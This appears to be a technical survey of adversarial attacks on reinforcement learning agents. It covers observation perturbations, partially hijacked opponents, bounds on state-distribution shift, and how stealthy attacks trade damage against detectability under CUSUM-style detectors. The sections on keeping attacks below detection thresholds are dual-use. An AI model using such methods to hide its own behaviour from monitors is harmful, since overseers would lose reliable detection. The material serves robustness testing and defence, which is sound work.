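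The published constant is also slightly too small. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step on a track and loses 1 on every step after it falls off. It never falls when its observations are correct, but an allowed false observation makes it step off with probability 0.001. With γ = 0.9, an attack at every step lowers its return from 10 to 9.802, a loss of 0.198, but the bound is only 0.182. The constant 2 max |R|/(1 − γ)², which is 200 here, is large enough. It is the average number of steps, 1/(1 − γ), multiplied by the widest possible gap between two returns, 2 max |R|/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, it is only about 1% larger than the published constant.

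The bound is loose, but it implies that a defender should control how much the victim's actions change, rather than how large the perturbation is. In the Atari game Bank Heist, a gradient attack with ε = 1/255 lowered an ordinary DQN agent's score from 1,308 to 56. With the same norm budget, an agent trained to keep its preferred action under such perturbations dropped only from 1,245 to 1,006, though a trained adversary might do more damage to it.

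### A few critical steps

In Pong, the paddle's direction hardly matters while the ball is far away. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked only when the victim strongly preferred one action to another, which suggests that a mistake would seriously hurt its score. They tested agents on five Atari games and kept pixel changes below 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking every step. Qu and colleagues later found that attacking about 1% of frames was enough to badly degrade a DQN agent's play in Breakout.

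Limiting the adversary to a quarter of the steps barely weakened it in these games, because attacking the other steps would have done little more damage. In the three-state world with the wide and narrow tracks, the adversary cut the robot's return from 10 to 1.9 with only two false pictures.

Timing matters less in some tasks. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked ordinary DQN agents without a norm limit. They attacked either every step or up to a quarter of the steps, again chosen by how much the victim's choice of action mattered.

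| Task | No attack | Up to a quarter of steps | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −20.8 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 19.6 | 1.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | 55.0 | −354.0 |
| Simulated driving | 40.3 | 20.8 | 9.8 |

In Pong, the result matches Lin and colleagues' finding. In Doom, a shooting game, the agent kept most of its score when the adversary could act on only a quarter of the steps. A Pong agent loses the point when it misses the ball, but a Doom agent may have time to recover between attacks. A cap on the number of attacked steps therefore restricts the adversary much more in some tasks than in others.

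An adversary limited to small changes in each image can also steer a victim to a chosen state. In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues picked target states by playing random sequences of actions, then tried to lead agents to them. In three of the five games, they succeeded more than 70% of the time when the target was up to about 40 steps away. They did less well in the other two games, where randomly moving enemies made the future harder to predict.

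### Steady pushes

Liang and colleagues' limit on change from one step to the next may remove only options that are of little use to the adversary. In the earlier example, the robot steers straight ahead and the adversary pushes it sideways by at most 0.1 at each step. If each push may differ from the last by only 0.02, the adversary needs five steps to build up to full force, and the robot falls after 12 steps instead of 10. The limit mainly rules out rapid switching between left and right, which would do little harm because the pushes would cancel out.

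Liang and colleagues tested their attacks on five simulated walking and running robots. A robot using one of the best earlier defences stayed stable under ordinary perturbations but tended to fall to one side under the more restricted attack. The team's own agents, trained against adversaries with the new limit, scored on average 45% higher under these observation attacks than agents using the strongest earlier defence.

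For that earlier defence, the attack did the most damage with ε̄ = 0.02 and became weaker as Liang and colleagues relaxed the limit. A looser limit still allows the more damaging attack, so the less restricted adversaries must have failed to find it. Liang and colleagues suggest that the limit helps by narrowing the search to promising attacks. If so, tests with independent perturbations had made some defences look stronger than they were, even against the kind of attack their designers built them to resist. Setting the limit close to zero weakens the attack, because the perturbation can then hardly change.

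The advantage may be specific to tasks such as walking, where a steady push upsets a robot's balance. When Sun and colleagues applied the same idea to image attacks on a defended Freeway agent, the agent scored 28.5 with the limit on change and 29.0 without it, a difference well within the spread of the results.

Lost return may not be the most important damage an attack does. Xu and colleagues study agents that must also keep a separate safety cost, such as a count of collisions, below a threshold. They estimate the worst cost by assuming that the victim always takes the most costly action that any observation in the norm ball could trigger. This calculation ignores the limit on change between steps, so an accurate estimate also covers independent attacks but may exaggerate the cost of the gradual attacks that the method targets.

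### Small changes and unchanged meanings

A norm doesn't measure changes in what an image depicts. Removing a distant pedestrian from a camera image changes a few pixels a lot, while faint noise changes every pixel a little. A limit on the maximum norm can rule out removing the pedestrian but allow the noise, even though only removing the pedestrian changes what a careful driver would do.

Sun and colleagues found that many defences had benefited from being tested against attacks that leave the content of an image unchanged. In a driving simulator, visible noise of up to 15/255 per pixel left pedestrians and bicycles recognisable and in place. Some recent defences clean each image with a generative model before the agent acts, which easily removes such noise. Attacks that changed the content of the image were much more damaging.

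The table shows results for one of these defended agents in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. Structural similarity compares the false image with the true one, and a value of 1 means they are identical.

| Attack | Score | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Norm limit of 1/255, three attacks | 30.0 to 30.8 | above 0.99 |
| Norm limit of 15/255, four attacks | 28.5 to 29.4 | 0.59 to 0.75 |
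| Changed content, first version | 21.8 | 0.999 |
| Changed content, second version | 10.6 | 0.990 |

Raising the norm limit fifteenfold made the images look much worse but hardly affected the score. The images with changed content were closer to the true ones by this measure, yet lowered the score far more. They lie outside the norm ball, so a guarantee for observations inside it does not cover them.

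No attack was best on all six measures that Sun and colleagues used, and some of the gaps between attacks were smaller than the spread of the results. The more damaging version of their own attack departed further from the true scene. They describe a conflict between three properties: changing the meaning of an image, fitting what the agent has just seen, and staying close to the true scene. Existing attacks achieved at most two of these well. Sun and colleagues leave open whether any attack could achieve all three.

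A perturbation inside the norm ball can also change the meaning of a sensor reading. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that crashes into a wall because its GPS position is slightly wrong. If the wall is 5 centimetres away and the allowed error is 10 centimetres, a permitted reading can place the car on the wrong side of the wall.

### What a per-step limit guarantees

A per-step limit gives a stronger guarantee over short runs than over long ones. Suppose no allowed false observation shifts the victim's action probabilities by more than δ in total variation. The attack then changes the action at any one step with probability at most δ, and the probability that it changes any action in T steps is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^T. With δ = 0.01, this bound is about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100. The norm budget alone does not provide this guarantee, because δ also depends on how sensitive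 the victim's policy is to changes in its observations.

A limit on each step can keep the damage small over longer runs in tasks where mistakes are easy to undo. But an adversary can still wait for a moment when one mistake is irreversible, or gradually lead the victim into states it rarely visits in normal play.

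## Limits on how far the visited states may shift

A tester who wants to rule out a gradual drift into unfamiliar states can allow only attacks that keep the distance between the state distribution d of normal play and the distribution d' under attack within a chosen cap δ. Distances here are in total variation unless stated otherwise, so a cap of 0.05 means that an attack may shift at most 5% of the discounted time from some states to others.

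A limit on how far the state distribution may shift is hard to enforce directly in a large game, because the distribution is hard to compute. Liu and colleagues (ICLR 2024) instead limit how often the adversary has control, and prove that this also limits the shift.

### Partial control of another player

In their setting, an attacker has hijacked another player in the victim's environment, but only partly. At each step, the adversary chooses that player's action with control probability ε, and the original policy chooses it otherwise:

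π_mix(b|s) = (1 − ε) π_orig(b|s) + ε π_adv(b|s).

The adversary looks for the policy π_adv that minimises the victim's return. It controls the player completely when ε = 1, as in the experiments of Gleave and colleagues, and there is no attack when ε = 0.

Liu and colleagues handle partial control without a new training method by rewriting the game as one in which the adversary always acts but its actions have weaker effects. Each reward and each next-state probability becomes a weighted average of what the adversary's action would produce and what the original policy would produce. Against a fixed victim, the game is still an ordinary Markov decision process, so the adversary has a best attack that never randomises.

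### From control to a shift in states

The proof follows the effect of partial control from a single action to the whole run. It starts with the hijacked player's policy. In any state s,

TV(π_mix(·|s), π_orig(·|s)) = ε TV(π_adv(·|s), π_orig(·|s)) ≤ ε,

because the two policies differ only in the part that the adversary controls.

The attack leaves the victim's policy and the rules of the world unchanged, so play from a given state can turn out differently only if the hijacked player acts differently. The distribution of the next state therefore moves by at most ε in total variation. Liu and colleagues prove a more general result for every f-divergence, including KL divergence: for each state and each action of the victim, the attack changes the distribution of next states by no more than it changes the hijacked player's action distribution. Even a victim with a perfect model of how the world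 normally responds to it would see a discrepancy of at most ε in total variation at any one step.

These small changes accumulate. The state distribution satisfies the balance equation

d = (1 − γ)ρ + γPd,

where ρ is the distribution of starting states and Pd is the distribution one step after a state drawn from d. Under attack, the same equation holds with d' and P'. Subtracting one from the other gives

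d' − d = γP'(d' − d) + γ(P' − P)d.

Moving two distributions one step forward under the same rules never increases the distance between them, so the first term contributes at most γ TV(d', d). The second contributes at most γε. Therefore

TV(d', d) ≤ γ TV(d', d) + γε, and so TV(d', d) ≤ γε/(1 − γ).

The published bound, 2γε/(1 − γ), has a factor of 2 because Liu and colleagues measure the shift by the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) derives the same kind of bound directly in total variation for a program that copies an expert. The program's small errors accumulate in the same way, even without an adversary.

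The last step goes from states to return. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let r(s) be the victim's average reward in state s. The return is then Σ d(s) r(s)/(1 − γ). The attack can change r(s) by at most ε, if the reward depends directly on what the other player does, and it can move at most γε/(1 − γ) of the time to worse states. Adding the two effects gives

lost return ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) × [ε + γε/(1 − γ)] = ε/(1 − γ)².

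Liu and colleagues state a bound of 2ε/(1 − γ)². Their proof multiplies the sum of absolute differences by the largest reward. The resulting bound would be right for rewards between −1 and 1, but it is twice as large as necessary for rewards between 0 and 1.

If the reward depends only on the state, the direct effect disappears, and a shift of δ lowers the victim's return by at most δ/(1 − γ), a fraction δ of the maximum return. The same bound holds if the reward also depends on the victim's own action, as long as the victim reacts only to the current state. An adversarial policy leaves the victim's observations accurate, so such a victim behaves as usual in each state it reaches.

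This is only an upper limit on the damage, since unfamiliar states can be harmless, as Gleave and colleagues found with random opponents.

### A fall that the adversary can always cause

Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 on every step until it falls off the track, and nothing afterwards. A second vehicle normally keeps clear, and the robot then never falls. Whenever the adversary has control of the vehicle, it rams the robot, which falls at the end of that step and stays down. With γ = 0.99, the return is

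Σ γ^t (1 − ε)^t = 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

| Control probability ε | Return | Actual state shift | Bound on shift, γε/(1 − γ) | Lost return | Bound on loss, ε/(1 − γ)² | Published bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 99.0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 91.0 | 0.090 | 0.099 | 9.0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.005 | 66.9 | 0.33 | 0.495 | 33.1 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 50.3 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 49.7 | 100 | 200 |
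| 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.95 | 19.8 | 95.2 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

An adversary that controls one step in a hundred halves the robot's return. In every row, the fraction of the return lost equals the state shift, because the robot spends all the time it would have spent on the track in a state that gives no reward.

A cap of 0.05 on the shift therefore guarantees a return of at least 95. To stay within it, the adversary must keep its control probability at or below about 0.00053, or one intervention in roughly 1,900 steps. If we read γ as the chance that play continues after each step, a run lasts 100 steps on average, so the adversary intervenes at most about once every 19 runs.

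The bound on the shift is accurate for small ε but too large for bigger values, because it counts every intervention as if it did new damage. Only the first one makes the robot fall. We can get a better bound by asking whether the adversary has had control yet. If it hasn't had control in the first t steps, play has gone exactly as normal, so the distributions of the state at step t differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Averaging this over all steps with the usual discounting gives

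TV(d', d) ≤ γε/(1 − γ + γε).

This bound never exceeds 1, and the ramming attack reaches it exactly. No smaller bound that uses only ε and γ can hold for every game.

### When the bounds say nothing

Liu and colleagues conclude from their bound on the return that an attacker needs a sufficiently large budget to do much damage. They add that the bound may not be tight, especially when γ is close to 1, and that longer games give the attacker more opportunity. With γ = 0.99, a common choice in such tasks, a budget of 1% can be large enough.

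The maximum return is then 100. The published bound on the loss reaches 100 at ε = 0.005, so it rules nothing out from there on. Without the unnecessary factor of 2, it stops being informative at ε = 0.01, almost the same point as the bound on the state shift. Liu and colleagues' experiments use control probabilities from 0.2 to 1. At ε = 0.2, their bound on the loss would be informative only for γ below 0.6, when play lasts less than 2.5 steps on average. At the same ε and γ = 0.99, the better bound on the shift allows a shift of up to 0.95, so it is informative but offers hardly any protection.

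The same difficulty arises in training methods that improve a policy in small steps. These methods use similar bounds to limit how much the visited states change from one version of the policy to the next. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) shows that the standard guarantees become uninformative as γ approaches 1, even though the average rewards they describe stay finite.

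Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, replace the factor 1/(1 − γ) with a coefficient τ, which depends on how quickly the system forgets. Roughly, τ is the discounted number of steps for which it still matters where play started. Their version calculates τ for play under the new policy, which here means under attack. If we exchange the roles of the two policies in their argument, τ describes normal play, and the bound becomes

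TV(d', d) ≤ γτε.

If a fallen robot stays down, τ is 100 in normal play and the original bound applies. If a rescue crew instead puts a fallen robot back on the track with probability 1/2 at each step, τ is about 2. At ε = 0.2, the bound is then 0.39 and the actual shift is 0.28. A cap of 0.05 on the shift lets the attacker control each step with probability about 0.027, or one step in 37, which is 50 times as much control as when falls are permanent.

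The victim's ability to recover therefore matters as much to a tester as the control probability. However, calculating τ exactly requires the full table of transition probabilities. Dai and Gluzman give a general upper limit for τ, but it grows with the number of states, so it does not help with simulated robots that have continuous joint angles.

The shift also depends on where the adversary changes its behaviour. Liu and colleagues' bound uses the largest change in the player's policy in any state. According to *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (2018), such bounds can be needlessly large if two policies differ greatly only in rarely visited states. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) instead uses the average change over the states of normal play. If a hijacked vehicle behaves differently only at one junction, which accounts for 0.1% of normal play, the largest change may be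 1 but the average is at most 0.001. The bound based on the average then limits the shift to 0.099 at γ = 0.99, the same limit as for an adversary with a 0.001 chance of control in every state.

### The same shift under false observations

The chain from actions to states also works for attacks on what the victim observes, with an extra step at the beginning. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets*, prove that

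TV(d', d) ≤ γ L_P L_π r_max / (2(1 − γ)),

where r_max is the largest allowed change to any reading, L_π limits how much the victim's action distribution changes for a given change in its observation, and L_P limits how much the next-state distribution changes for a given change in its action. A victim that reacts smoothly to its sensors has a small L_π. But the bound requires the world to respond smoothly too, and Chen and colleagues point out that this often fails in robot control. A foot that misses a step by a millimetre may not touch the ground at all.

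Chen and colleagues also propose a different way of setting the budget, because the same error can be harmless in one sensor reading and damaging in another. The tester chooses how much return the victim may lose, and a calculation then determines how far each sensor reading may be wrong in each state. An exact calculation would average the harm of each wrong action over the states visited under attack, which nobody knows in advance. Chen and colleagues instead average over the states visited in normal play and add a penalty for changing the victim's action distribution, to allow roughly for the shift in visited states. Their bound indicates that this shift can depend on both the victim's policy and its environment, so they tune the penalty's strength separately for each robot and training method.

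The experiments covered 12 combinations of simulated robot and training method, with γ = 0.99 and a tolerated loss of 20. With the penalty, the largest loss under four attacks stayed below 20 in ten cases and reached 24.5 and 60.5 in the other two. Without it, a single attack caused losses of 55 to 285. The loss of 285 was for an agent trained to make a two-legged "cheetah" run, whose normal return was about 422.

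The shortcut permits perturbations that are far too large. The shift in visited states may not account for all of the error, because the calculation also approximates the victim's policy near each state, and that approximation gets worse as the perturbations grow. The penalty also does not guarantee that the loss stays within the tolerance. In 48 tests with tolerances from 5 to 40, the measured loss did so 77% of the time.

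### How a cap removes options

A cap on the shift changes which attack is best, and geometry helps to explain why. Every attack policy produces a distribution x(s, b) over pairs of state and adversary's action. These distributions are exactly the solutions of a set of linear conditions. No share may be negative, and the time spent in each state must equal the time that flows into it:

Σ_b x(s', b) = (1 − γ)ρ(s') + γ Σ_s,b p_adv(s'|s, b) x(s, b).

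The solutions form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, possibly in many dimensions. We can recover a policy from any point in it by dividing x(s, b) by the total for state s. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) explains this for runs of fixed length.

The corners of the polytope correspond to deterministic policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves this for long-run averages by showing that a randomised policy is a blend of two others and so cannot be a corner. The victim's return is linear on the polytope, so it reaches its lowest value at a corner. This is another way to see why the best observation attack under a per-step limit is deterministic, as Zhang and colleagues found.

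A cap of δ on total variation means that the share of time spent in any set of states can rise by at most δ. Each such condition is a linear constraint that cuts off part of the polytope. What remains is still a polytope, and finding the best attack is still a linear program, as it is for the constrained planning problems in *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024). But the cuts create new corners that don't correspond to deterministic policies. If the cap rules out the strongest attack, the best remaining one is usually at one of these new corners, so it randomises.

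The earlier world with a wide track, a narrow track and a floor shows how such a limit affects an attack. With γ = 0.9, the robot's normal return was 10. Slowing the robot down cut this to 5 without changing the visited states. Luring it onto the narrow track, where it fell, cut the return to 1.9 but kept the robot away from the wide track for 90% of the discounted time. The table shows the best attack under three limits.

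| Limit | Best attack | Return |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | Lure the robot off the track in every run | 1.9 |
| State distribution may shift by 0.18 | Lure it off in 20% of runs, slow it down in the rest | 4.4 |
| State-action distribution may shift by 0.18 | Lure it off in 18% of runs, leave the rest alone | 8.5 |

A cap on the shift in visited states does not limit slowing, so the adversary could halve the return even with a cap of zero. A cap on the shift in the state-action distribution, which covers the true state and the victim's action, limits both slowing and luring. Slowing every run would then produce a shift of 1, and slowing does less damage than luring for the same shift. Testers of observation attacks should therefore cap the shift in the state-action distribution if they want to limit the lost return.

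The number of policies in the mixture depends on the number of constraints that matter. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, prove that, under mild conditions, a mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic strategies is enough for J constraints. In the example, one constraint matters and the adversary mixes two attacks. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, show more generally that a mixture of k + 1 deterministic policies can match any policy on k measures of performance. So an adversary in a world with n states could match the return and state distribution of any attack by mixing at most n + 1 deterministic policies.

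Some attacks deliberately cause the shift in visited states that a cap would limit. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward their adversary for spreading the victim's visits over more states, to steer the victim into vulnerable ones. An attack can also concentrate the visits on fewer states. With full control, the ramming vehicle keeps the robot on the floor for 99% of the discounted time.

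### Different attacks with the same shift

A state distribution is an average over runs and over time, and very different attacks can have the same average. In the ramming example, the adversary can produce a shift of about 0.05 in at least three ways:

- It rams with probability 0.00053 at every step.
- It picks 5% of runs at random, rams at the first step of each, and leaves the other runs alone.
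- It waits about 300 steps in every run and then rams.

In each case the return is about 95. The third attack doesn't randomise, because an adversary that can count steps doesn't need to. It also leaves the robot on the floor in every run that lasts long enough. If γ really is the probability that play continues after each step, only 5% of runs get that far. But testers often use γ = 0.99 for tasks that last 1,000 steps, and in those tasks the robot would spend about 70% of every run on the floor.

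A tester who cares about long runs should calculate the shift in visited states without discounting, over the actual length of a run. Chen and colleagues mention the same problem with their own budget, since discounting gives rewards late in a run very little weight.

The cap also doesn't depend on the order in which states are visited. A robot that alternates between two places has nearly the same state distribution as one that spends the first half of the run in one place and the second half in the other. Comparing whole observed runs can distinguish the two robots, but a limit based on that comparison is a different kind of constraint.

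### Which distance to cap

The choice between total variation and KL divergence matters most for states that never occur in normal play. Suppose an attack makes the robot spend 5% of its time on the floor. The table shows how both measures depend on the time it spends there without an attack.

| Normal share of time on the floor | Total variation | KL(d' ‖ d), averaged over attacked play | KL(d ‖ d'), averaged over normal play |
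|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | infinite | 0.051 |
| One part in a million | 0.050 | 0.49 | 0.051 |
| 0.1% | 0.049 | 0.15 | 0.046 |
| 1% | 0.040 | 0.04 | 0.025 |

Total variation gives new states the same weight as familiar ones. If the robot spends five per cent of its time somewhere it has never been, that counts the same as spending an extra five per cent in a familiar place.

A cap on KL(d' ‖ d) forbids new states completely, however briefly the attack visits them. Nakanishi and colleagues explicitly restrict false observations in a similar way, allowing their adversary to use only errors that have some probability under the expected noise. Forbidding new states is useful if unfamiliar states are dangerous in themselves. But the divergence depends heavily on probabilities that the tester can hardly measure. From a million steps of normal play, a tester can't reliably distinguish a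 state that occurs once in a million steps from one that never occurs, yet the table gives a divergence of 0.49 for the first and infinity for the second.

In the other direction, KL(d ‖ d') depends only on how much time the attack takes away from the states the robot normally visits, and it becomes infinite only if the attack keeps the robot out of one of them entirely. An adversary under this cap can therefore send the robot anywhere for a small share of the time, including to states it never normally visits.

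A cap on KL divergence in either direction also limits total variation, because TV ≤ √(KL/2). The *ACPO* (2023) paper on training with constraints notes that researchers usually use KL divergence in practice, even where their theory uses total variation. The converted cap can be stricter than necessary. To guarantee a total variation of at most 0.05, we would have to cap the KL divergence at 0.005. If the robot never falls in normal play, a cap of 0.005 on KL(d ‖ d') limits its time on the floor to 0.5%, while a cap of 0.05 on total variation would allow 5%.

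Total variation distance is also hard to use with continuous states. If a robot normally stands at exactly one position and an attack moves it by a millimetre, the two distributions don't overlap and the distance is 1, the maximum. Two finite sets of recorded joint angles also rarely share an exact value, so the tester has to group or smooth the data, and the result depends on the method chosen. Wasserstein distance avoids this because it measures how far the values have moved.

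### Measured shifts in robot sumo

Liu and colleagues tested partial control in RoboSumo, where two many-legged robots wrestle in a ring. Each robot senses the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints. The team ran matches between two ants, two bugs or two spiders, and trained each attack with PPO for 20 million steps. To measure the shift, they compared the victim's observations with and without an attack.

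An adversary with ε = 0.2 shifted the plotted observations much less than an adversary with full control that had the same win rate. A second comparison used the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, a version of Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances, for ε = 0.3, 0.7 and 1. In all three games, the attacks with partial control shifted the observations less than the attack with full control. KL divergence and Hellinger distance, a measure based on the square roots of probabilities, gave the same result.

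The comparison at equal win rates is more informative because it removes much of the effect that losing has on the victim's sensor readings. A losing robot may be tilted, pinned or falling, and its sensors then give unusual readings whatever its opponent did. Attackers with more control also win more. Against victims without special training, the attacker's score, which counts a draw as half a win, was 0.59 at ε = 0.3, 0.78 at 0.7 and 0.90 at 1. The larger Wasserstein distances at higher ε may thus partly reflect more defeats.

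The adversary with full control in the matched pair may not have been the strongest available, since the score rises steeply with ε in the other test. Partial control may therefore still have weakened the attack, despite the equal win rates.

That comparison also covers only selected readings. Liu and colleagues left out those with low variance, which they considered unimportant. But even a small change would be conspicuous in a reading that hardly varies in normal play, and leaving out such readings could hide it.

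The lists of the readings that vary most give a less clear picture. Each list names ten readings for normal play, ten for an attack with partial control and ten for one with full control. Among the bugs, eight of the ten readings from normal play stayed on the list under partial control and five under full control. Among the ants, nine stayed under both attacks, and among the spiders, six did. The lists don't measure how far the readings moved, so they don't contradict the distances, but by this measure partial control preserved normal play better than full control in only one game.

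The experiments don't test the bound on the state shift, which is vacuous at these control probabilities if γ is near 1. We also can't convert the Wasserstein distances into total variation. These distances depend on the relative scaling of positions, speeds and forces, so they aren't comparable between games.

To measure how much damage a cap on the shift prevents, a tester would have to train the most damaging attack within that cap, then repeat this for several caps. Liu and colleagues instead fixed the control probability and measured the shift afterwards. Training an adversary only to win does not penalize unnecessary shifts, so a different attack might have won as often while changing the victim's observations even less.

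## Limits on what the attacked agent could notice

Limiting how much an attack can shift the states the victim visits restricts where the attack can lead it, but the victim may not see where it is. For example, a robot can be lying on the floor while its falsified camera feed shows an ordinary stretch of track. Some researchers therefore limit the change in what the victim observes. They reason that an adversary trying to avoid detection has to keep this change small.

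### Three distributions an attack can shift

An attack can change the distribution of

- the true states that play visits,
- the victim's observations, and
- the true state-action pairs.

In general, only a cap on the state-action pairs limits the lost reward, because the reward depends on the true situation and on what the victim does in it. If a single decision pays between 0 and 1, a shift of δ in these pairs costs the victim at most δ on average. (If another player's action also affects the reward, the pairs have to include it.)

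A one-step example, adapted from *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022), shows that the other two caps are not enough. A depot has two gates. In each run, the left gate is open with probability 1/3; otherwise the right gate is. A camera shows the robot which gate is open. The robot picks a gate, gets a reward of 1 if it is open and 0 if not, and the run ends. A robot that trusts the camera always gets 1.

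An adversary that always swaps the picture reduces this to 0. But the camera then shows the left gate open in 2/3 of runs, which reverses the observed frequencies.

Suppose the adversary swaps the picture with probability x when the left gate is open and y when the right gate is open. The robot is wrong with probability x/3 + 2y/3. The camera shows the left gate more often than usual by 2y/3 − x/3. If this excess may be at most δ, then

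P(wrong) = 2x/3 + (2y/3 − x/3) ≤ 2/3 + δ.

With δ = 0, the strongest attack always swaps when the left gate is open and swaps half the time when the right gate is open. This leaves the camera's frequencies unchanged, and the robot earns 1/3. As δ, the allowed total variation, increases, the robot's return falls by the same amount, reaching 0 at δ = 1/3.

| Attack | Shift in true states | Shift in observations | Shift in state-action pairs | Return |
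|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Swap, but keep the frequencies | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Always swap | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |

Only the shift in state-action pairs matches the loss. The shift in observations can also be larger than the loss. If a fault made every picture slightly brighter, no picture would look exactly as before, so the shift in observations would be 1, but a robot that still picked the right gate would lose nothing.

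The published example uses different rewards, and the attack that keeps the frequencies unchanged leaves the victim with an average reward of 1/6. Those figures fit a reward of 2 for a correct answer in the rarer state and 1/2 in the more common one.

A robot that ignores the camera and always picks the right-hand gate averages 2/3 per run whatever the adversary does. No policy can guarantee a higher average, because the adversary could show pictures at random in their usual proportions, which would make the camera uninformative. Ignoring the camera loses 1/3 per run when there is no attack, so against the attack that preserves the picture frequencies, trusting the camera is better as long as fewer than half of runs are attacked.

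In industrial control, *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) similarly separates an attack's impact from its detectability. It measures impact by the divergence in a plant's states and their estimates, and detectability by the divergence in the measurements.

### What a cap means for a detector

Franzmeyer and colleagues' adversary minimises the victim's return subject to

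KL(normal ‖ attacked) ≤ ε,

where both distributions are over whole runs of the victim's observations and actions. Because the cap covers whole runs, it also restricts changes in the order of events, which a cap on the state distribution ignores. In simulated control tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues found that attacks under such a cap still did damage but were much harder to detect than earlier attacks, both for software and for people.

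To see what such a cap means for a defender, consider a detector that looks at one run and either raises an alarm or doesn't. It can raise a false alarm in normal play or miss an attack. Its alarms are one particular event, and by the definition of total variation, an attack can change the probability of any event by at most TV. Therefore

P(false alarm) + P(miss) ≥ 1 − TV(normal, attacked).

Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves that the best detector reaches this limit. This detector raises an alarm whenever the observed data are more likely under the attack than under normal play. For one run of the depot against the adversary that always swaps, it raises an alarm when the camera shows the left gate. Its false-alarm rate and miss rate are then both 1/3, and their sum equals the limit of 1 − 1/3.

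KL divergence gives weaker limits but is often easier to work with. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues, 2025) uses two lower bounds on the same sum of errors, 1 − √(KL/2) and ½ exp(−KL). The first is tighter up to a divergence of about 1.6, but above 2 it is negative and so gives no limit.

A limit on the sum doesn't separate the two errors, which matters because a defender usually needs false alarms to be much rarer than misses. *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (2026) shows that separate limits come from the KL divergence in both orders. If a detector raises false alarms with probability α and catches attacks with probability p, then

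KL(normal ‖ attacked) ≥ α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − p)),

and the same holds in the other order if we exchange α and p on the right. The table shows the highest possible chance of catching an attack within one run when the divergence is capped at 0.05.

| False-alarm rate | Cap on KL(normal ‖ attacked) | Cap on KL(attacked ‖ normal) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 5.5% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 1.3% |

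Franzmeyer and colleagues' definition caps the KL divergence from normal play to play under attack, with normal play as the first argument. This order gives the defender more to detect than the reverse order would, because it permits rare events that never occur in normal play. A defender who observes even one such event has proof of an attack.

KL divergence adds up over independent runs, so a defender can eventually detect any attack whose divergence per run is above zero, however small. To keep both error rates at or below 5%, a detector needs a total divergence of at least 2.65, which takes at least 53 runs at 0.05 per run. Always swapping at the depot produces 0.23 per run, and a defender can get both error rates below 5% with 23 runs by counting which gate the camera shows more often.

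### How long detection takes

The standard method for a defender who watches continuously, without fixing the number of runs in advance, is CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"). For each new observation, it computes the logarithm of the ratio between the observation's probability under attack and its probability in normal play. It adds these values up, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower.

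Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, studied how fast any such procedure can be. When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible average delay, in the worst case, is about

delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / information rate.

The information rate is the KL divergence per step, averaged over attacked play. It is measured in nats, each of which multiplies the odds in favour of an attack by about 2.7. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in terms of how many nats the detector must collect, which depends on the permitted rate of false alarms, and the average number each observation supplies. With one false alarm per million steps, the detector needs ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats. If an attack supplies 0.01 nats per step, detection takes about 1,400 steps.

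Because of the logarithm, reducing false alarms adds little delay to detection. In a simulation of a closely related method in the survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), reducing the probability of a false alarm from 12% to about six in a million increased the average delay only from 7 steps to 28. The information rate affects the delay much more, as the depot example shows. The table is based on a rate of one false alarm per million runs.

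| Shift in observations | Robot's return per run | Nats per run | Runs until the alarm | Reward lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0 | no limit | no limit |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.0055 | 2,500 | 1,800 |
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.022 | 640 | 490 |
| 0.33 | 0 | 0.23 | 60 | 60 |

A defender who ranks attacks by lost return per run would prepare for the wrong one, because the attack that ranks highest does the least harm before it triggers the alarm.

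### The information rate of an attack on actions

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, apply this theory to an adversary that replaces the victim's actions. The victim sees the true states and knows which action it chose, but not which action the environment received. It can therefore notice the attack only if the next state is a surprising result of the chosen action. The information rate is

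I = average of KL(P'(·|s, a) ‖ P(·|s, a)) over attacked play,

where P gives the normal probabilities of the next state after the victim chooses a in state s, and P' gives them under attack. Successive states are not independent, but the formula for the delay still holds with this average, provided that play settles into a stable long-run pattern.

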